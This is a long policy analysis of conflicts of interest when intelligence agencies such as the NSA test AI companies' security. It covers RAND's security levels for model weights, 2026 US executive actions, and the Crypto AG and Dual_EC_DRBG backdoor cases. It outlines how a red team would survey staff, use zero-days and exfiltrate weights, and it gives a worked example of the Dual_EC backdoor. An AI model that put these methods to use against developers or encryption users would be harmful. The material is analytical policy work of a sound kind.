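# Conflicts of interest when intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies

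## Why the best-equipped testers have other interests in an AI company

A security assessment examines how well an organisation can resist attack. The more demanding ones include a simulated attack by a red team, a group that the organisation authorises to break into its systems and find weaknesses before a real intruder does. Private firms sell this service, and several AI companies buy it. But very few organisations outside governments can imitate a hostile state that has made one company a priority target. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA). Its offensive mission includes intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign computer systems (together called signals intelligence), and its defensive mission is to protect systems on its own side. The NSA's skill as a tester comes largely from its offensive work, which also gives it interests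 that an AI company may not share.

Testing a company's security is a different job from testing what its model can do. Evaluators can learn whether a model can write an exploit by using it, but a red team has to get into the company to learn whether a spy could steal the model. Most of the American government's announced work with AI developers is testing what models can do. *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, in The Decoder, reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run more than 40 model evaluations and has agreements with five large developers.

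### Model weights and security level 5

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights first. The thief avoids the cost of training, which estimates at the time put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and pays only to run the model, at perhaps half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer also loses control of the copied model, so the thief can ignore usage limits and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, strip out safeguards that training put into the weights themselves.

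States have further reasons to be interested in an AI company. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that China would gain most from models that American companies have not yet released. It could use them to find software flaws, speed up its own AI research, or transfer their abilities to smaller models that need fewer of the chips America restricts. The article argues for government involvement, but readers can accept its account of the incentives without accepting that remedy.

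RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over a hundred of them a year. Security level 5 (SL5) means that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The SL5 benchmark requires that weights be kept on a network with no outside connection except for production use, with eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. It also requires a defending team that hunts for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker.

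In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts consulted for the report disagreed considerably about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore better treated as a goal than as a standard a company can be certified to meet.

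Work towards SL5 has started, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on RAND's work and on American rules for classified facilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* still describes the best current practice at AI companies as short of SL5. Anthropic's published framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promised strong protection against criminals and against broad, untargeted state programmes, but left out state attackers who devise novel attacks for one target. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called security at the leading developers far from adequate against attacks that a state prioritises.

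### Why researchers want a government team

AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), so they may be defending against outdated attack methods. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) add in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that government red teams can use this intelligence to copy what Chinese or Russian hackers actually do. Government teams can also test for longer. A private engagement typically lasts two to three months, according to the websites the researchers reviewed, whereas the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months assessing a civilian federal agency.

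Nevo, who led the RAND work on weights, goes furthest. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises under the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception of staff and insiders' login details, and the company would have to fix critical findings quickly. Nevo doubts that the market will produce such security on its own, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and loses ground to competitors if it alone slows down to prevent one. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also recommends that teams from the intelligence agencies test the infrastructure companies use to build their models.

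Mitch and colleagues are more cautious. Government red teams are short of staff, and companies may worry about their intellectual property and their customers' privacy, or expect regulators to act on any weakness found. The researchers suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders, though this gentler exercise is probably less realistic.

### What the tester learns at each step

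An assessment at this level would begin with scoping, in which the company and the agency agree what the team may attack, for how long, and who will see the results. To set sensible limits, the company has to explain where the weights are stored, which suppliers can access them and which failures it fears most. RAND's benchmark for level 3 already gives an elite outside team access to design documents and code, while its benchmark for level 4 treats details of the weight-protection system as secrets. The tester therefore starts with information that would also help anyone planning to steal the weights later.

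The team then does reconnaissance. It maps the machines that face the internet, the software on them and the routes between them, and it studies the staff. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, so a team that takes the list seriously has to work out which engineers have debts, relatives abroad or a poorly secured home computer. The breach of the password company LastPass began with an old flaw in media software on an employee's own machine. Notes on the staff would be just as useful to an intelligence officer looking for recruits. They would stay useful even if the company rebuilt its network after the exercise, because it can't change facts such as who an engineer's relatives are.

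Then the team breaks in and works its way inward, through software flaws or with other people's credentials. The passwords it gathers work only until the company changes them, and its hidden access tools only until somebody removes them. A zero-day in widely used software is worth much more. According to RAND, large attackers look for such flaws because they pay for the search once and can use the result in many operations. If the team gets in through a common remote-access product, it has found a way into every other organisation that runs the same version.

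An agency risks losing a zero-day each time it uses one, because the defenders may record the flaw, and recorded flaws are soon fixed. The risk is higher in a purple-team exercise, where the defenders are watching the attack. The agency may well withhold its best tools for this reason, in which case the company passes an easier test than a real adversary would set.

The testers try to reach the weights, and RAND's level 4 benchmark includes deliberate attempts to take them out of the building. If the team takes the real file, the agency holds a working copy of the company's main product. The rules could instead have the team move a dummy file of the same size, since frontier weights run to terabytes and much of the test is whether anyone notices that much data leaving. Even then, the team may see training code, research notes and customers' conversations on the way. RAND also notes that a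 model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, so a promise to delete data would not remove it.

In the last step, government teams report their findings and rank the repairs. Others sometimes benefit from this work. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2023 advisory in which the NSA and CISA used their teams' assessments to warn the public about common mistakes in setting up networks. But until the company finishes the repairs, the report lists working ways to break in, and the agency may keep a copy. The agency also decides what to leave out, and the company has few ways to tell whether the team missed a flaw or chose not to mention it.

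### Four conflicts of interest

Several of these by-products are useful to an agency that spies, and some of the judgements it makes as assessor affect its other work. The examples below concern Larkfield, an invented frontier developer (a company that builds models at or near the limit of current capability).

The agency may keep secret a flaw it finds. Fixing the flaw protects Larkfield and everyone else who runs the software, but it also stops the agency from using the flaw to enter foreign networks. Governments call the choice of whether to report a flaw an equities decision. For example, the team might enter Larkfield through a flaw in a commercial firewall but report only the weak passwords it found behind the firewall, because colleagues are using the same flaw to read a foreign ministry's mail.

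The agency may use its access to collect intelligence. Developers store conversations with customers in many countries, and a team authorised to test a server can reach the data on it. While checking whether Larkfield's logs are secure, the team copies the queries of a foreign shipping firm that the agency has been following for a year.

The agency may also prefer weak protection, because its work includes reading other people's data, which is easier when commercial products have security gaps. It can act on that preference through its advice as well as through sabotage. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for encryption keys that nobody can recover and no alternative means of access, but the agency advises Larkfield to keep a recovery key "for emergencies", knowing that it might later want that key itself.

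Finally, the agency may be judging a company whose product it buys or wants. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Under an executive order of June 2026, the agency's director also decides which models are advanced enough for the government's voluntary testing programme. That role concerns models and gives the NSA no authority to attack a company's network, but it already makes the agency both a customer and an evaluator. At Larkfield, the assessors soften a failing grade because their own analysts would lose the company's newest model if the grade stood. An agency could also give a harsh grade to gain leverage in a dispute over price or terms of use.

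In all four Larkfield stories, somebody breaches trust by withholding a finding, copying data, giving slanted advice or bending a grade. A structural conflict exists whenever the people who owe the company a full and honest assessment answer to an institution that would gain from something else, even if no breach ever occurs. An accountant who owns shares in the firm under audit has such a conflict even if every figure is right. Evidence of a breach has to come from a leak, a log or a lawsuit, but anyone can see a structural conflict from an agency's missions and reporting lines. The two also need different remedies, because punishment may deter breaches but leaves the structural conflict in place.

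There appears to be no publicly known case of abuse of a state-run security assessment of an AI company. Mitch and colleagues list reasons companies might refuse a government red team but cite no such case, and neither does Nevo. This is weak reassurance, because such exercises are still largely proposals and a company would find it hard to detect abuse by an intelligence agency.

### Where the agency's interests match the company's

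There is a serious argument that these worries are overdone, because an agency that depends on American AI has strong reasons of its own to keep rivals away from it. According to Defense One (2026), unnamed officials told the New York Times that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an official's statement that Mythos had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said the model broke into almost all classified systems, but Defense One reports that another official thought he had misunderstood. Even if only the more modest account is right,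 a rival that stole such a model could use it to find flaws in the same American systems.

The risk of tampering gives the agency a similar motive. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, since the government would be among the victims. This reasoning makes even keeping a zero-day secret less attractive. RAND notes that capable attackers regularly find flaws years before anyone reports them, so China may also know about a flaw that the agency leaves open at an AI company.

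This argument seems right about foreign states stealing weights, but it's less convincing elsewhere. An agency can want Larkfield to be secure against China but accessible to itself. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, though it warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. An agency can also read customers' conversations without making them more useful to its rivals. The argument doesn't help with the fourth conflict either. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a newer version of Mythos in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. An agency that has lost access in this way will want its supplier well protected, but it will also be reluctant to write an assessment that would make it lose access again.

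## The NSA as assessor of American AI companies

### A security centre inside a spy agency

If the NSA does assess AI companies, its AI Security Center will probably do the work. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's outgoing director, announced the centre on 28 September 2023. According to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023), he placed it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The Collaboration Center works with private firms and foreign partners to protect American defence contractors, chiefly from China and Russia.

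The NSA says the centre's goal is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities, other intelligence agencies and the rest of government. "Intel-driven" presumably means that the centre's staff use what the agency's spies learn about foreign hackers, so the staff depend on the offensive side of the agency for their best information.

The centre reports through the Collaboration Center to the NSA director, who is responsible for both signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The director answers to the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the work of the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. Everyone in the chain of command from the NSA director upwards therefore has an interest in collecting intelligence. A reorganisation planned for October 2026 to January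 2027 may change the security centre's place in the organisation. It will add a mission centre for AI, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

The centre got its present name in autumn 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 20 October the NSA (2026) was issuing guidance as its Super Intelligence Security Center, which the agency's website still listed under the Collaboration Center. Only the wording seems to have changed. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. Military guidance described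 in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* also leaves the rules on security, privacy and purchasing unchanged.

The October guidance is an example of the centre's public work. It lists ten practices for companies whose AI agents take unintended harmful actions during a test, such as breaking into an outside system or moving sensitive data. The centre wrote it with CISA, the Commerce Department's testing centre and others. The NSA can give this kind of advice without entering a company's network.

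### Two mandates from June 2026

Trump signed two documents in June 2026 that expanded the NSA's work with AI developers. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a test of what models can do. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June, offered companies help with their own security. The two are easy to confuse because both rely on voluntary cooperation and name the NSA director.

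| | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agencies examine | How good a model is at hacking | How well a company protects its AI |
| Who is in charge | The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials | The defence and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the NSA director act together |
| What the company provides | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Whatever the two sides agree, possibly including access to staff, networks and data centres |
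| Can the company refuse? | It can refuse access but not the label | Yes |
| Deadline | 1 August 2026 | 3 October 2026 |

### How a model becomes "covered"

Under section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.

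The order's text has the director determine the threshold but doesn't clearly specify who applies it to each model. Defense One and the law firm Ropes & Gray both interpret it to mean that the director also decides on individual models. The ambiguity makes little difference to a developer, since whoever sets a secret threshold largely controls the result.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" outside government that will receive the model early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), but Trump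 rejected it hours before a planned signing in May. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

Section 3 expressly rules out any licence or permit for new models, so a company may lawfully release a covered model that the NSA has never seen. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the "covered" label itself isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". He is right, although the order attaches no penalty to the label. The developer may not learn how its model scored, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

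Companies may still find it hard to refuse access. Ropes & Gray expects a voluntary scheme that most large developers join to become the standard everyone else has to meet. The administration also has stronger tools, and other developers will know it has used them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

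None of this requires the NSA to attack a developer's network, but the agency may still learn information relevant to the developer's security. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the programme to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own red-team tests. It also warns that federal systems holding such details could attract hackers. Testing a model can therefore give the government some of the information a security assessment would, without telling the company anything about its defences.

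### Help with a company's own defences

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes much closer to the security assessments that researchers have asked for. It gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. The officials were the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director, working through the AI Security Center. The memorandum names one threat, "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers.

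The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint "AI red-team exercises", help with vetting staff, joint research, and physical and cyber protection for data centres. The agencies may also give AI companies technical support like the support they give defence contractors, who can already get free security services from the Collaboration Center. Everything on the list is optional, so a partnership could consist only of a monthly briefing on Chinese hackers and still satisfy the text.

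The red-team exercises may not test a company's network. In the AI industry, "red-teaming" often means trying to make a model misbehave, and the memorandum doesn't define the term. Its definition of AI security is broad enough to cover hardware, data centres and cloud services, so a simulated break-in would fit, and the surrounding items on staff and data centres also suggest that the exercises would include one. Still, an agency could attack only the model and claim to have carried out the instruction.

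Helping to vet staff and guard data centres will raise the problems described in the previous section, and so will the exercises if they do target the company. The companies are also potential suppliers to the agencies, because under the same memorandum the agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay".

The published text protects companies less in a security assessment than in the model test. Under the executive order, access to a model is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Section 4(c) contains no such list, although a team inside a company's network could learn far more than people only testing its model. No published rule covers whether the agency must report every flaw it finds, what it may copy, or whether intelligence officers may see the results. The individual agreements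 or a classified annex that was due in early September could settle these questions.

The memorandum forbids the security agencies from using American AI for unlawful surveillance, a rule the privacy group EPIC dismisses as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The rule covers only the use of AI systems, so it would not apply to a red team that copied customers' conversations without using AI, though other laws might. The memorandum also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

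### What the agencies had done by December 2026

The model test is further along, although the public knows little about it. On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the document, the test measures or a starting date. The White House did tell developers that month that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

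The secrecy soon led to a dispute. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September and criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished a week later. The public doesn't know how many models the NSA has labelled as covered, if any, or which developers have given it early access.

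Even less is publicly known about the security partnerships. The deadline for them was 3 October, and by December no agency or company appears to have announced one under section 4(c). Partnerships may exist in secret, since both sides have reasons not to tell foreign hackers which defences they are working on. Or the agencies may have missed the deadline or settled for informal talks.

Cooperation on a related problem is better documented. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises a joint statement of 2 December in which the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of national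 security systems to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor any equipment they couldn't fix at once (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

This episode shows that developers will bring sensitive findings to the NSA and that the agency will act on them to protect American systems. But the relationship is awkward because part of the NSA's job is breaking foreign encryption, so a discovery of this kind is also useful to its offensive mission. The joint statement didn't identify the affected systems, and outsiders can't tell what else the agency did with the information.

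The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, which replaced the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration set up in 2023, has meanwhile kept working. In May 2026 it agreed to test more companies' models before release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) quotes its director, Chris Fall, on the need for independent and rigorous measurement. Executive Order 14409 gave the Commerce Department a smaller role. The agencies consult the department when they design the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it before deciding that a model is covered. The centre has since taken a "super intelligence" name as well, and it still evaluates models rather than the security of the companies that make them.

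The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, now leads the administration's wider work on AI. On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). It will also review how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar.

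Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, became intelligence director in August and is also one of the four officials responsible for the security partnerships. If a company complained that the NSA had misused what it learned in an assessment, the complaint might therefore reach a White House adviser who also heads the intelligence community. His stated priority is speed. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." That concern could make him keen to protect American models from theft, but it gives him less reason to worry about what the NSA learns while assessing them.

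Six companies promised in a voluntary accord of 29 September to undergo external audits, and in December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These audits mostly concern how models behave, including whether they break into other systems. The published commitments don't require anyone to test whether a foreign state could steal the weights.

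### What "access to all the models" can mean

Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was going to "take advantage of that". He didn't say which companies he meant or whether any had shown the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could cover several arrangements, with quite different consequences for a developer.

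The NSA might use a model through the company's service, as other customers do. The company then keeps the weights and can record the agency's queries and cut off its access. Or the company might install a version on government computers. It would then see less of what the agency does and, depending on how it sets up the system, might have to hand over a copy of the weights. The NSA could also use a model to look for vulnerabilities in the government's classified networks, which would test the government's security rather than the company's.

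Early access under Executive Order 14409 is another kind of access, meant for evaluating the model before trusted partners receive it. To enter the developer's own network, the agency would need separate permission from the company, probably through a partnership under section 4(c).

Kosiba spoke mainly as a customer. He said the agency had used AI for decades and now wanted much more capable systems, and he promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that its use of them was lawful. It is not improper for an intelligence agency to want good software, but the NSA also decides which models are covered. The lower its director sets the threshold, the more models qualify for early access by the government, so an agency that wants all of them has a reason to set it low.

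Several things limit this incentive. Developers can refuse access, the director has to consult other officials, and the NSA can buy many models once they are on sale. The order's requirements on "use" could also stop the agency from using a model in its own operations during the 30 days. This would be a valuable safeguard for a company that wants to be evaluated but doesn't want to become a supplier. But the framework is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it includes this safeguard.

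### Secrecy and the missing second opinion

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) sets out the critics' case most fully. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the model test with drug approval and car safety rules. In those fields, regulators publish their criteria and take comments, and courts or independent experts can later examine the records. The NSA, by contrast, applies a secret standard. Hickok finds no requirement for an unclassified report to Congress, no role for Congress's auditors and no way to get the criteria through a freedom-of-information request. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the NSA treats companies alike.

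She overstates one part of this, because an executive order can't repeal the Freedom of Information Act or take away Congress's power to investigate. But the act exempts properly classified records, and members of Congress would have to start an inquiry themselves, so she is largely right about the practical result. Her worry that the secrecy will spread also has some support, because news broke days after the order that the administration had asked the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

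The order doesn't explain why the NSA should decide rather than a civilian agency, but the reasons can be inferred. Judging when a model's hacking skills become dangerous requires knowing what skilled hackers can already do, and the NSA knows this better than almost any other part of government. It can compare a model's results with methods that foreign states use and that no public benchmark contains. The centre was also working with industry before Trump signed the order. Hickok herself gives the main argument for secrecy, which is that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

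These are good reasons to involve the NSA and keep the test questions secret, but much weaker reasons to give one interested agency the final decision. The government could let cleared experts from the Commerce Department repeat a sample of the tests, or have an inspector general compare the treatment of different developers, without showing the questions to anyone who lacks a clearance. It could also publish how many models it has labelled and the rules on what the NSA may do with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues similarly that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

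Critics have paid less attention to the security partnerships, where an independent check would matter more. The NSA could not reasonably publish a list of ways to break into an AI company, so the public will never be able to judge such an assessment directly. Someone with a clearance and no stake in intelligence collection would have to confirm that the team reported what it found and took nothing it shouldn't have. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may oversee this work, but the published memorandum does not assign any inspector, court or outside auditor to do so.

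## Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

Larkfield's recovery key was invented, but two real cases show agencies working to keep other people's encryption weak. The CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold weak machines to foreign governments. The NSA got Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, adopted as an American standard. Its design allows for a backdoor, a hidden way around a system's protection that is put there on purpose.

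### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, was working with American codebreakers by 1951. According to Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South*, he agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best machines only to countries that the US government approved. The agreement was with his friend William Friedman, a leading American cryptographer. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes the later stages. The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs. A Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee concealed the new owners, and Siemens was to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

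Dover and Aldrich say the machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys, and did not give away their keys as early press reports held. The NSA designed the cipher for the company's first electronic machine so that its output looked random but had a structure the agency could exploit. The agencies still had to intercept each message and break it with powerful computers. Trusted countries could buy a strong version, but the list of trusted countries shrank over time, losing Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted by 1977, compared with an estimated 29% or less without the company.

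Dover and Aldrich write that over 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives over sixty. Neither source explains its count. For decades, the buyers trusted Switzerland's neutrality and its reputation for good engineering, rather than a security agency's certificate, even though an American author had described the arrangement in print in 1982.

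Some customers found the weaknesses. When the Argentine navy discovered one in 1979, the company's chief executive offered a repair that the NSA had designed, which made the machines harder to break but not too hard for the NSA. Customers sometimes got a real repair from engineers who didn't know who owned the company, or didn't share the owners' aims. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, fixed a voice encryptor for Syria so well that the NSA could no longer decrypt the traffic. Crypto Museum reports that the chief executive dismissed him in 1977, though Frutiger says he left by choice.

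The partnership broke up after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992. After his release, he said publicly that he believed the machines were rigged. The BND feared exposure and agreed in 1993 to sell its share to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA kept the company until its break-up in 2018. The full story came out in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television published a joint investigation. They had obtained an internal CIA history and German commentaries on it. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) summarises the investigation.

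The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, then questioned 32 current and former officials. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee judged the CIA history authentic, despite mistakes about Switzerland. It also found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service didn't stop the exports. It collected technical details so that it could read the same traffic, and later did so with American consent.

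When the Swiss federal police began asking in 1994 who owned Crypto AG, the intelligence service misled them by saying it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company. The police gave up in 1995 without an answer. In 1997, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarising their inquiry. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its own intelligence collection and its relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement, and that only ministers had the authority to make that choice. The service told no defence minister about the operation until 2019, so most ministers never had the chance to decide.

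The committee found the cooperation lawful but held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions. It made twelve recommendations, according to Swissinfo. It also believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, partly because Swiss officials could inspect and influence the designs. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that another Swiss manufacturer, which Swiss television identified as Omnisec, had sold insecure devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to the bank UBS.

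### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Computers make secret encryption keys from random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can make the same keys. Most software gets these numbers from a generator, an algorithm that expands a short random seed into a long stream that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the generator's internal state. Dual_EC_DRBG is one such generator. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published it with three others in a June 2006 standard. The NSA had supplied the design and argued for including it.

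The generator works with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of numbers, x and y, that satisfies a fixed equation, and there is a rule for adding two points to get another. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can do this almost instantly even when s has nearly eighty digits, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from Q and sQ.

The standard prints two points, P and Q, for everyone to use. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and repeats two steps:

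1. It calculates sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and gives out the remaining 240 bits as its output.
2. It calculates sP and takes the x-coordinate as the next state.

(The published version orders these steps slightly differently, which makes no difference to what follows. The bit counts are those for the smallest of the standard's three curves.)

Because P and Q lie on the same curve, there is some number d for which P = dQ. An outsider who has only P and Q can't feasibly find d. But whoever creates the points can choose Q and d first, compute P = dQ, and publish only P and Q. To anyone else, they look the same as two points chosen at random.

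Suppose somebody who knows d has seen the whole of sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker never needs to learn s itself. With the next state, the attacker can calculate every later output, including numbers the computer will use as secret keys, until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

The 16 missing bits add little security because they have only 65,536 possible values, and the attacker can try them all. About half of the values don't correspond to any point on the curve. Each of the others gives a candidate for the next state. The attacker calculates the output each candidate would produce and compares it with the next few bytes of the real stream. Two extra bytes are usually enough to eliminate nearly all the wrong candidates. Each x-coordinate on the curve belongs to two points, with opposite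 values of y, but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker can use either.

A small example shows the same trick with ordinary numbers. Replace the curve with multiplication modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Powers then take the place of multiples, so the output is Qˢ, the next state is Pˢ, and the secret relation is P = Qᵈ. Nothing is cut off the output. Take Q = 5 and d = 3. Then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. Start the generator at s = 7:

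| State s | Output (5ˢ) | Next state (10ˢ) | Output cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

An eavesdropper sees only the column of outputs, but one who knows that d is 3 can cube the first output, 17, to get the next state, 14. They can then calculate the next output, 13, before the generator produces it. The last two columns always agree because 17 is 5⁷, so its cube is (5³)⁷, or 10⁷. With numbers this small, anyone can find d by trying 1, 2 and 3, but on the real curve the same search would take longer than the age of the universe.

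### The warning of 2007

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They couldn't calculate d for the published points, so they made their own points with a known d and ran the attack on those. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They suggested cutting off many more bits and generating a new random Q for each use.

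People who had worked on the standard already knew of the idea. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had filed a patent application in 2005 that described how someone could use such points to recover the generator's state. In 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST scientist, had asked by email where Q came from. A contractor working on the draft replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and added that Q could have come from a more open method, but "NSA kyboshed this idea". NIST released the exchange in 2014.

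The more open method would have taken almost no effort. A designer can feed a publicly known phrase through a scrambling function and turn the result into a point. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns d. The standard described how users could generate their own points verifiably. But to get the government's certification for cryptographic modules, a product had to use the published points, so a company that generated its own would have lost access to federal customers.

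In 2004 RSA, a well-known American security company, made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in its BSAFE software toolkit. Other manufacturers built BSAFE into their products, often without choosing a generator themselves. Many cryptographers wrongly assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC_DRBG, because it was perhaps a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same document and mathematicians had shown in 2006 that its output was slightly biased.

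### The documents of 2013 and the payment to RSA

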